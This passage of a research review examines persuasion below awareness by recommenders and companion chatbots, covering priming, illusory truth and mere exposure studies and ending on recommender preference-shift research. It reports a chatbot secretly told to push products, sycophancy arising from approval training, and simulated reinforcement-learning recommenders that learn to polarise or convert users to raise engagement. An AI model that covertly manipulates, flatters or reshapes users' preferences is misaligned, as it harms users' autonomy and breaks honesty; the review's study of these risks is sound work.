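# Persuasion below awareness by recommendation algorithms and AI companions, and its effects on users over time

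## What does it mean to be persuaded below the threshold of awareness?

Sub-threshold persuasion is a change in what a person believes, prefers or chooses that comes from an influence the person does not notice. Psychologists have been interested in it since the nineteenth century. Today, concern about it is mostly about two kinds of software, recommenders and companion chatbots. A recommender selects and orders content for a user by predicting what that user will respond to, such as the next video on TikTok or YouTube. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the company that made it intended that use.

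In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had regular e-book readers pick a book with the help of a shopping chatbot that had been secretly instructed to push certain titles. Most readers picked one of those titles, and fewer than a quarter reported any bias. The readers saw the whole sales pitch, but most didn't recognize it as one.

So "without noticing" means more than "without seeing". It covers three different situations, and people arguing about feeds and chatbots often switch between them.

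An *undetected stimulus* is a message that the person does not consciously perceive. This is the strict meaning of "subliminal", and the one behind the old fear of slogans flashed on cinema screens. For example, a feed could insert a brand name into a video for a few thousandths of a second, or a voice chatbot could mix in a word too quiet to hear. Both examples are invented, and neither product needs such methods to persuade people.

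In *undetected influence*, a person perceives a message clearly but does not notice that it steers them. For example, someone sees three marathon clips near the top of their feed and decides to take up running, but attributes the decision to a general wish to get fit. Someone else discusses two job offers with a chatbot that responds warmly to one and flatly to the other, and comes away feeling that they reasoned it through alone.

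In *undetected accumulation*, each exposure shifts the person too little for them to notice, but the shifts add up over time. A feed might show slightly angrier political clips each week, or an AI companion might agree every evening that the user's sister is being unfair.

Whether small shifts add up is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a feed moves a person's attitude by 0.01 standard deviations (SD) a day, too little to notice. The SD is a unit for comparing effects across different measures. If nothing fades, the shift after 100 days is a full SD, which is large. If a tenth of the accumulated shift wears off each day, the total levels off at 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1 SD, however long the person keeps scrolling. A shift of 0.1 SD is small for one person but can matter across a population.

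### When has somebody not seen something?

For undetected stimuli, "threshold" has a technical meaning. Unfortunately it has two of them.

To find the *objective threshold*, an experimenter flashes a shape and makes the volunteer guess: square or circle? If the volunteer does no better than chance over many trials, the shape lies below the objective threshold. Researchers usually score this with a measure of sensitivity, d′:

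d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of squares the volunteer calls "square", F is the proportion of circles they call "square", and z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Blind guessing makes H equal to F, so d′ is zero. A volunteer with H at 69% and F at 31% has a d′ of about 1.

A stimulus is below the *subjective threshold* if people report no experience of it. Experimenters often ask them to rate what they experienced on a four-point scale, from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" to a clear image.

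The threshold of awareness is hard to define because people often say they saw nothing and then guess correctly more often than chance. In the 1880s, Peirce and Jastrow had volunteers compare pressures on the finger, and they beat chance while reporting no awareness of a difference. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who rely on the objective threshold take any better-than-chance performance (d′ above zero) as a sign of awareness, while those who rely on the subjective threshold take the same d′ as proof of unconscious perception, so two laboratories can publish opposite conclusions from identical data. Looser standards make the problem worse. The paper describes an influential study by Marcel that counted anyone below 60% accuracy as unaware, although chance was 50%. The finding did not replicate under stricter criteria.

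Neither test is clearly the right one. Reports of experience depend on how cautious the person is, so two people with the same faint glimpse may answer differently. In forced guessing, tired volunteers stop trying and so look less aware than they were, and an experimenter determined to reach true chance performance may make the image so faint that there is no effect left to find. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), written by 32 researchers with quite different views of consciousness, recommends using both tests wherever possible and reporting when they disagree. The philosopher Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes the advice but expects the dispute to continue because the two camps differ about what consciousness is. In an informal survey in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to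 perceptual processes*, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% thought that nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

Stockart and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where people perceive a stimulus but don't notice its effect on them. Those cases matter most for feeds and chatbots. A post in a feed is in plain view, so showing that a user could see it does not establish whether they noticed its effect.

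### Not knowing one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give a cause that sounds plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. This argument still frames the debate about whether people know what influenced them.

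Their best-known evidence comes from a mock consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 male psychology students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the word pairs doubled the rate of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

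Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A more recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stockings study is about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. That may well be a good defense of introspection, but a shopper who doesn't notice what caused their choice has still been influenced without knowing it.

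People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they discussed busing in groups of three like-minded students plus a fourth, whom the experimenters had given arguments for the other side. Opinions shifted substantially, and most of the pro-busing students ended up against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned them that the answer would be checked against the earlier form. Students in a control group remembered accurately. Those who had been pro-busing remembered, on average, having been against it, and no student said that the discussion had changed their position.

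This was one large shift in a single conversation rather than an accumulation of small ones, but it suggests why small shifts could add up unnoticed. If people reconstruct their old opinion from their present one, they can't tell how much their opinion has changed.

By contrast, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that people have some insight into their own choices. Online volunteers in the United States made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Outsiders who saw the same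 choices estimated the weights less accurately, which suggests that the volunteers knew something about their decisions that the choices alone didn't show. The volunteers were also more accurate than decision scientists had predicted.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues tested attributes that were on the screen and that anyone would accept as reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to do well in that situation, though not by introspection. Position in a row, the order of a feed and the warmth of a reply are different kinds of causes. A user might know exactly how much they care about a film's plot without knowing why they were shown these six films out of thousands.

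### How a feed and a companion chatbot work

Companies differ in the details, but a typical recommender goes through roughly these steps each time a user opens the app.

1. A fast filter cuts millions of items down to perhaps a few hundred candidates, usually ones that resemble what this user, or similar users, responded to before.
2. A statistical model estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click, like, share or comment, and how long they will watch.
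3. The software combines those estimates into one score, for example score = a × P(click) + b × P(share) + c × expected watch time. The company picks the weights a, b and c.
4. The software sorts the candidates by score, applies some rules (no five clips in a row from one account, say), inserts advertisements and displays the result.
5. It records what the user does, and those records feed into the next round of predictions.

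The responses in step 2 are called engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. An engagement score doesn't measure what the user will want next month. Step 5 closes a loop in which, according to CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, each interaction refines the profile that picks the next items. This loop makes the data hard to interpret. If the predictions improve over a year, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, three explanations are hard to tell apart: the software may have built more accurate profiles of its users, the users may have changed on their own, or the software may have trained them into habits that raise its score.

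A companion chatbot starts from a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word well enough to continue almost any conversation. Developers then train it on people's approval. Usually, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users. Because people sometimes prefer a reply that takes their side to a more accurate one, this training is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its replies less accurate.

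Two further parts, a persona and a memory, turn the model into a companion. The persona is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that gives the companion a name, a character and a way of talking. The memory holds notes from earlier conversations, which the software adds to the model's input so that the companion can ask, for example, how a user's exam went. CFG reviews evidence that "I" and phrases such as "I am here for you" make a system seem more human and raise users' trust, and that people respond socially to such cues even when they know they are talking to a machine. Kopp (2026), in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, adds that commercial chat systems can also store which approaches worked on a given user. Outsiders will find it hard to check how much companies do this.

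The two systems can therefore influence people in different ways. A recommender mostly selects and orders things that other people made, so its influence is similar to that of the row of stockings. A chatbot writes its message on the spot and can fit the argument, tone and timing to one person.

### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the definition of manipulation that most discussions of online influence start from. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which removes their acceptable alternatives,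 both happen in the open. Deception counts as a form of manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to steer somebody without their knowledge.

Only some nudges are manipulative. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, intended to influence what people choose. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think. Putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside awareness and uses a bias, though they allow that a good enough purpose might justify it.

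The obvious objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that plenty of it is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, guilt trips and threats to withdraw friendship, all of which can work on people who see what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, which seems strained for nagging. Ashton and Franklin agree with the objection, as does Klenk in *Rethinking Manipulation*. On Klenk's rival account, influence is manipulative when the manipulator picks whatever method works and does not care whether it reveals good reasons to the target. Intention also matters less on this view. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues that the influence need only be non-accidental. This standard covers recommenders and chatbots, because what a system optimises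 for explains its effects even if nobody planned them.

If manipulation must be hidden, a clear enough label could end it, but if indifference is enough, a feed tuned only for watch time remains manipulative even with a label on every post. Indifference seems to describe these systems' behaviour better, while hiddenness is easier to test in an experiment. Here, "manipulation" means influence that works either by being hidden or by bypassing a person's judgement, though legislators have written their own definitions.

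Sub-threshold persuasion is broader than either. The students in the busing experiment heard spoken arguments and changed their minds without noticing, even though this was close to ordinary persuasion. Whether such persuasion causes harm is a separate question. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, insist that anyone who claims manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy must support the claim with data.

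### What a study has to measure

A study that claims to show sub-threshold persuasion needs a comparison group, a measured change in belief or choice, and a test of awareness.

The comparison group matters because recommenders send people material they already lean towards. A teenager whose feed fills up with guitar videos may love guitars more by summer, but the cause could be a friend who started a band. The cleanest way to separate the effect of a feed or chatbot from other causes is to randomly assign people to different feeds, or to a neutral or slanted chatbot.

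A study of persuasion has to measure something about the person. Clicks and watch time are not enough on their own, because they depend on what the system showed. Researchers can detect a preference shift, a change in what a person wants, only if everyone answers the same question or chooses from the same options afterwards.

Awareness is the easiest part to measure badly, because the share of people who notice an influence (the detection rate) depends heavily on the question. In the word-pair study, almost nobody mentioned the pairs unprompted, but when the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Agreement proves little by itself, because for some of the target words, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced. Researchers should therefore ask the same question of people who were not steered, to learn how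 often they also say yes. It also helps to ask for specifics. Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether they had sensed any bias, then asked those who said yes to name the favoured books. Their study also used random assignment and offered a real book as the prize, so it meets all three requirements for a single shopping session.

Measuring how persuasion accumulates takes more than a single session. Researchers have to record people's opinions at the start, follow them for weeks or months, and then compare how much each person thinks they have changed with the recorded change. They can't rely on asking people at the end what they used to believe, because those memories may have changed along with the opinions.

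## Which psychological effects work without awareness, and how strong are they?

The best-known claim about undetected stimuli is one of the least reliable. On 12 September 1957, according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, market researcher James Vicary called a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic* for six weeks. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* reports that Vicary claimed sales rose 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coke. He had no control group, so even if the figures were genuine, he couldn't have ruled out other causes, such as a hot summer or a hungry crowd. Other researchers failed to replicate his result. According to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, he admitted to *Advertising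 Age* in 1962 that his data were "too small to be meaningful".

In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times, too briefly to read, while volunteers did a visual detection task. A control group was shown the meaningless string "Npeic Tol" instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The hidden brand name made people more likely to pick Lipton Ice, but only if they were already thirsty. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna had earlier reported, in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, that hidden words about thirst made a drink advertisement more persuasive, again only to thirsty people.

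Later attempts to repeat the drink experiment have had mixed results. Some marketing researchers found the effect in thirsty consumers, even in a simulated shop. But Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* reported only hints of it among 230 people, and no effect in a second experiment with 146 people, all made as thirsty as possible. At most, a flashed brand name may tip the choice of someone who already wants a drink.

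Hidden words have one effect that replicates well. When volunteers sort words into pleasant and unpleasant as fast as they can, they tend to be quicker if a hidden word with the same tone comes just before. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing*, a 2021 review, reports that several teams confirmed this for hidden words that the volunteers had already practised sorting when the words were visible. So people can, to some degree, process a stimulus they don't detect, but a faster key press doesn't show that their preferences have changed.

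### Images altered to fool machines

A newer kind of faint stimulus comes from computer vision. An image classifier is a program that assigns probabilities to labels such as "cat" or "truck". To fool one, a researcher takes a picture x and searches for a small change δ that makes the wrong label as likely as possible:

maximise P(cat | x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the change faint. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 2 no pixel changes by more than 2. The classifier may now label a picture of an omelette as a cat, while a person still sees an omelette, perhaps with a little noise.

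Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people. In three of their experiments, each with nearly 400 online participants, people looked at two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one of these experiments, the researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". At an alteration strength of ε = 2, people picked the version that matched the alteration on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. A classifier that wasn't used to make the images picked it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with ε and averaged roughly 3 to 7 percentage points above chance over strengths from 2 to 16.

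The effect Veerabadran and colleagues found is small, even in a task designed to reveal it. Both pictures showed the same omelette, so their obvious content didn't help people answer. When participants were asked to identify a single altered image, they made few mistakes. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), had found that people's agreement with machines on other sets of fooling images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for superficial cues such as colour and for the choice of answers. Veerabadran and colleagues rule out some simple explanations, since people answered differently about the same pair of images depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks.

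The researchers did not test whether an altered photo could make a politician look more trustworthy or change anybody's vote or purchase. But they point out that a weak bias can matter if a program applies it to millions of images.

### The failure of behavioural priming

Much of the older evidence for influence without awareness comes from experiments with words that people could easily read. In one by John Bargh and colleagues, students unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, then walked more slowly down a corridor. Only one of 19 participants seemed aware of the words' influence. This would be a clear case of undetected influence if the effect were real.

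In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with automatic instead of manual timing and failed to reproduce the slowing. They also objected that it was unclear whether the original participants had been unaware of the words, the way they walked, or the link between the two.

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), from a blog that examines the reliability of psychological research, reviews the 15 tests of the effect that researchers had reported by 2012. Together, they were compatible with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to 1.0, which is extremely large. Researchers who did not reproduce the original result had often presented this as the discovery of a new condition on which the effect depended. Larger studies, with methods and analyses registered in advance, have since mostly failed to find the effect. A companion page, Replication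 Index's *Priming Automatic Behaviors* (2026), reviews similar claims about eating, helping and studying, and concludes that there is no strong evidence that subtle cues reliably change everyday behaviour without awareness.

This should lower confidence in claims that a single word or picture can make people act. Effects of repetition have held up much better.

### Liking what has become familiar

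People tend to like things more after seeing them several times. Robert Zajonc introduced this "mere exposure effect" in 1968. In a typical experiment, volunteers see unfamiliar shapes, faces or nonsense words, some once or twice and others many times, then rate how much they like each one. Psychologists have since published hundreds of studies of the effect.

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking first rises with repetition and then falls. A simple formula for such a curve is

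liking = a + b·n − c·n²

where n is the number of exposures, b reflects the early gain and c the later decline, perhaps from boredom. Liking peaks at n = b ÷ 2c. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, report the peak from that analysis as about 62 exposures. I wouldn't treat 62 as a constant of human nature, because the curve differs between materials. *Headlines win elections*, a 2023 study of invented news coverage, notes that the effect is usually reliable at about 10 exposures but can reverse for some materials at 30 or more. Montoya and colleagues found the rise and fall for pictures and other visual material but not for sounds.

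In *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* (2018), 24 participants preferred advertising images they had seen before to new ones. The average gain in preference was 0.48 times the spread of the individual gains, which is moderate, though the sample is tiny. The researchers excluded one other person who had worked out the experiment's purpose. This is a rather crude test of awareness, because someone could fail to guess the purpose and still suspect that familiarity had affected their ratings.

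It is less clear whether mere exposure works for things people do not perceive at all. Early studies suggested that the effect was even stronger for hidden images, but these are usually shown for less time than visible ones, and short exposure itself strengthens the effect. When *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013) matched the exposure times, liking rose only for the images people were aware of. Attention also seems to help. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people came to like letters, non-words and abstract images more if they had mentally rehearsed them.

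None of this reveals how long the extra liking lasts once the exposures stop. For beliefs, there is a good measurement.

### Believing what has been repeated

Repeated claims seem truer than new ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes a study in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate how true claims seemed, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then rate a mix of old and new claims two and four weeks later. People gave the repeated claims higher ratings, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation of this "illusory truth effect" is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

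Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants, nearly all from Europe and North America, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimate that repeating a statement makes it seem truer by 0.37 SD, after correcting for small studies with null results that seem to be missing from the literature. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17 SD. If half of readers would find a headline believable the first time they saw it, a shift of 0.17 SD would raise that to about 57%, assuming opinions follow a bell curve.

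Knowledge and prior commitments offer limited protection against the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found the effect even when claims conflicted with people's existing views. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from general warnings that some statements might be false, but the effect shrank to 0.10 SD when people had to judge each statement's truth the first time they saw it.

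Hassan and Barber measured how belief in a statement grows with repetition. In their second experiment, 57 American adults aged 21 to 35 read trivia statements up to 27 times in one online session. A week later, they rated these and new statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
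| 27 | 4.87 |

The first exposure added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning each repetition adds less than the one before. They found no statistically significant gain beyond nine exposures.

The effect also fades over time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, showed 567 British adults a set of trivia statements once, then tested them on different parts of the set immediately and after a day, a week and a month. On a seven-point scale, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.14 points. I would give this result more weight than earlier comparisons between separate studies, which suggested that the delay made little difference, because Henderson and colleagues followed the same people throughout and registered their analysis in advance.

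In their figures, the advantage also faded more slowly as time passed, whereas the simple calculation of accumulation assumes that a fixed share of a shift wears off each day. The advantage fell by about 43% in the first day, then by about 6% a day for the rest of the week, and by about 3% a day after that. Most of a fresh boost disappears quickly, but a small part lasts for weeks, and later repetitions might build on it.

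Children show the effect too. In *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection* (Lemaire, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 432 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 132 young adults in France rated the accuracy of real and fake headlines, half of which they had already seen. All the age groups rated the repeated headlines as more accurate, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Lemaire and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the effect in five-year-olds. These results don't show whether adolescents and adults respond alike to other kinds of influence, such as pressure from friends.

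Few of these studies test whether participants realise that repetition has made a statement more believable. Repetition can backfire if people suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme repeated, up to seven times, that microcredit had reduced poverty. The repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, and they trusted the speaker less.

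### Liking by association

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing after seeing it together with something pleasant or unpleasant. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, give the example of an unfamiliar soda brand that people like better after seeing it alongside pleasant pictures.

Psychologists disagree about whether people have to notice the pairing for it to work. Some think the mind can link the soda to the good feeling automatically, while others think people must first notice that the soda goes with nice things, which then leads them to like it. The best evidence for the automatic view came from a "surveillance task" published by Olson and Fazio in 2001. Participants watch a stream of pictures and words and press a key whenever a target appears. Between targets, one unfamiliar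 Pokémon character repeatedly appears beside pleasant words and images, and another beside unpleasant ones. Afterwards, participants say which character they prefer and what they remember of the pairings.

Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, reviewed 23 earlier studies using this task. The average effect without awareness was 0.20 SD. Correcting for unpublished null results reduced it to 0.07 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero. They then ran the task on 1,478 people, mostly students, in 12 laboratories. Olson co-authored the study, and he and Fazio had approved the procedure. The task took about 11 minutes. Each character appeared 20 times with words or images of one kind, and participants gave their preferences in the same session.

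The result depended on how participants were classified as unaware. Using the original rule for excluding aware participants, Moran and colleagues found a small preference for the character paired with pleasant items. Under three other rules, they found no such effect. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Unaware attitude formation in the surveillance task?* and traced the positive result to people who had been partly aware of the pairings. In *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) paired images with pleasant or unpleasant sounds. They found conditioning for images shown for a full second, but not for images shown very briefly.

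The evidence currently favours the view that people need to notice the pairing, but it isn't conclusive. Questions at the end of a session test memory, and someone may have noticed a pairing at the time and then forgotten it. Other researchers have shown that a common method for separating aware from unaware effects is biased against finding unaware ones.

This dispute is only partly relevant to sub-threshold persuasion, because someone could notice the pairing without realizing that it had changed what they like. The awareness questions in the surveillance task weren't designed to detect this.

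### What ordinary repetition in a feed or chat could do

None of these experiments used a working recommender or a companion chatbot, so the rest of this section is inference.

Illusory truth seems the most likely of these effects to occur in a feed. People scrolling through short videos rarely stop to rate each claim for accuracy, and in the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, passive reading produced an effect of 0.47 SD. They found no significant difference between exact repetition and paraphrase, so six creators who each say in their own words that seed oils are poisonous might work about as well as one creator saying it six times. A recommender that shows the topic again every day or two would also renew the effect before much of it had faded.

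The gains from repeating one claim shrink quickly, so a feed would probably influence people more by repeating many related claims a few times each. Each claim would then get its own large first boost. Trivia experiments can't show whether fifty slightly more believable claims add up to a changed opinion.

A companion chatbot could produce the same effect if it remembered one idea and kept repeating it, for example that the user's sister takes advantage of them. That idea is more opinion than fact, but *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) lists opinions and moral judgements among the claims that repetition makes more convincing. The user might also get suspicious, as Koch and Zerback's readers did, particularly if the chatbot used the same phrase every night.

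Mere exposure could plausibly make a user like a creator's face, a logo or an AI companion's avatar more. The effect should weaken as the user gets bored, although a recommender that responds to skipped videos might replace the material before that happens.

Conditioning would need regular pairings, such as one brand's advertisement always following the funniest clips, or a companion becoming noticeably warmer whenever the user talks about staying in. Users could see both parts of the pairing, so conditioning could work on them even under the stricter theory.

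Undetected stimuli, such as hidden words or specially altered pixels, are the least likely to arise this way, because showing people more of the same posts does not create them. Somebody would have to add them or build a system that did. Laboratory results so far suggest they would gain very little by doing so.

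## How can a recommender change what people want?

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier choices helped to produce. Suppose someone lingers on a video about restoring old knives, mostly because they are too tired to scroll. The software records a long watch time and puts three more knife videos in the next day's feed. The user watches one because it's there, and the software raises its estimate of their interest again. After a month, the feed is full of knife videos, and the user has a history of watching a lot of them.

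The software's predictions look accurate whether the user has come to like knives, as research on mere exposure would predict, or the feed has just stopped offering much else.

This loop can run without any reward for changing people. Some training methods, however, do reward a recommender for changing its users.

### How influence can pay without anyone planning it

A *myopic* recommender scores each recommendation by the immediate response, such as a click. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. A recommender trained this way can instead score a whole series of recommendations by the total engagement that follows.

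Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a toy example in which a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first hates them. The first one reduces the recommender's reward by 100 points but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one earns 100 points. The loss and gain cancel out after two steps, and over three or more the recommender gets the highest total reward by converting Bob.

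The programmers never have to mention conversion. They only ask for the largest total, and each part of that total depends on Bob's tastes at the time:

total = reward(item 1, tastes at step 1) + reward(item 2, tastes at step 2) + …

A recommender can give up reward on an early item and still increase its total reward if that item changes the person's tastes so that later items bring in more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible states and can't go back after changing. If the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then over a long enough time horizon every optimal strategy includes changing the person.

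Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes may produce more engagement than others, either because there is more content for them or because they are stronger.

Making the system myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate results, removes some but not all of these incentives. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes the user's trust, and only a system that optimizes for longer-term results can account for that loss. According to the 2024 paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons.

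Designers can also mistakenly believe that they have built a myopic system. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study what happens when an algorithm changes the data that will later determine its score, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender could raise its accuracy by changing what readers care about, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Under some training methods, the algorithm never learns to exploit such opportunities, and Krueger and colleagues examine how easily that protection fails.

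In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point on the next move. The researchers set the training to count only the current move, so the program should never learn to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. Then, without changing the reward, they added a common extra step in which many copies learn side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Copies that had recently cooperated tended to have high scores when the copies were compared, so the selection step kept them.

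Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news service. The extra step made the recommender accurate sooner, and also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the extra step caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers built the simulation so that a top story always increased interest in its topic. The experiment therefore shows that a change in training can speed up such shifts, but not that real readers respond this way.

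They also tried to remedy this by rotating the recommenders among separate groups of readers, so that no recommender stayed with a group to benefit from a change it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarised its simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) worry about "user tampering", in which a recommender raises long-term engagement by altering people's opinions. They report that Facebook had already begun to use reinforcement learning in its systems.

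One definition of user tampering compares the recommender that training actually produced with the one that the same training would have produced in a hypothetical world where recommendations couldn't affect anyone's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real one exploits user tampering. The definition doesn't refer to intention, which makes it easier to apply to software.

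Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. Each user received 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed, based on some social media research, that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own side. They capped the chance of a click at 75%.

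A rough calculation shows why that assumption matters. Thirty left-wing posts at a 40% click rate would earn 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that ten right-wing posts were enough to raise this user's click rate on left-wing posts to the cap. Those ten posts would earn about one click, and twenty left-wing posts afterwards would earn 15, for a total of 16.

The trained recommender found a strategy much like this. With left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their responses to centrist and left-wing posts. It then showed mostly right-wing posts for a quarter of the session and left-wing posts for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The centrist user couldn't be polarised in this simulation, and for that user the recommender matched existing tastes. During the right-wing phase, a left-leaning user's feed might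 have looked like an attempt at balance.

A much simpler program reached similar totals. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. So the recommender didn't need to polarise people to do well, but training produced the polarising strategy each time the researchers repeated it.

The simulation shows what a learning algorithm may do if opposing posts polarise people, but it can't show that opposing posts have this effect. It is also tiny, and nothing outside the feed changes the simulated users' minds. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic algorithm that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually. The neural-network versions suited to large platforms have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless one.

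### Forecasting a shift, and penalising it

If a company could forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes, it could check the recommender before releasing it. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes a way to make such forecasts from the records platforms already keep of the lists users saw and the items they picked.

The method represents a user's tastes as a list of numbers u and an item as a list of numbers x. The value of the item to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. A fixed formula turns values into choices:

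P(user picks x) ∝ e^(β u·x), among the items on offer

A larger β makes the choices more predictable. The researchers then train a neural network to estimate u from a user's past choices, and judge each estimate by how well it predicts the next choice. Because the network processes the history step by step, it also learns how tastes tend to change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it offer a list to a simulated user. They then draw the user's choice, update the estimate of u, and repeat.

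A forecast doesn't settle whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and instead name a few "safe" ones, then treat large departures from those as suspect. One benchmark is no change at all from the user's starting tastes. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the tastes that the user would have developed if the lists had been random. They use this as a rough substitute for life without the recommender. The penalised system then aims for a combined score:

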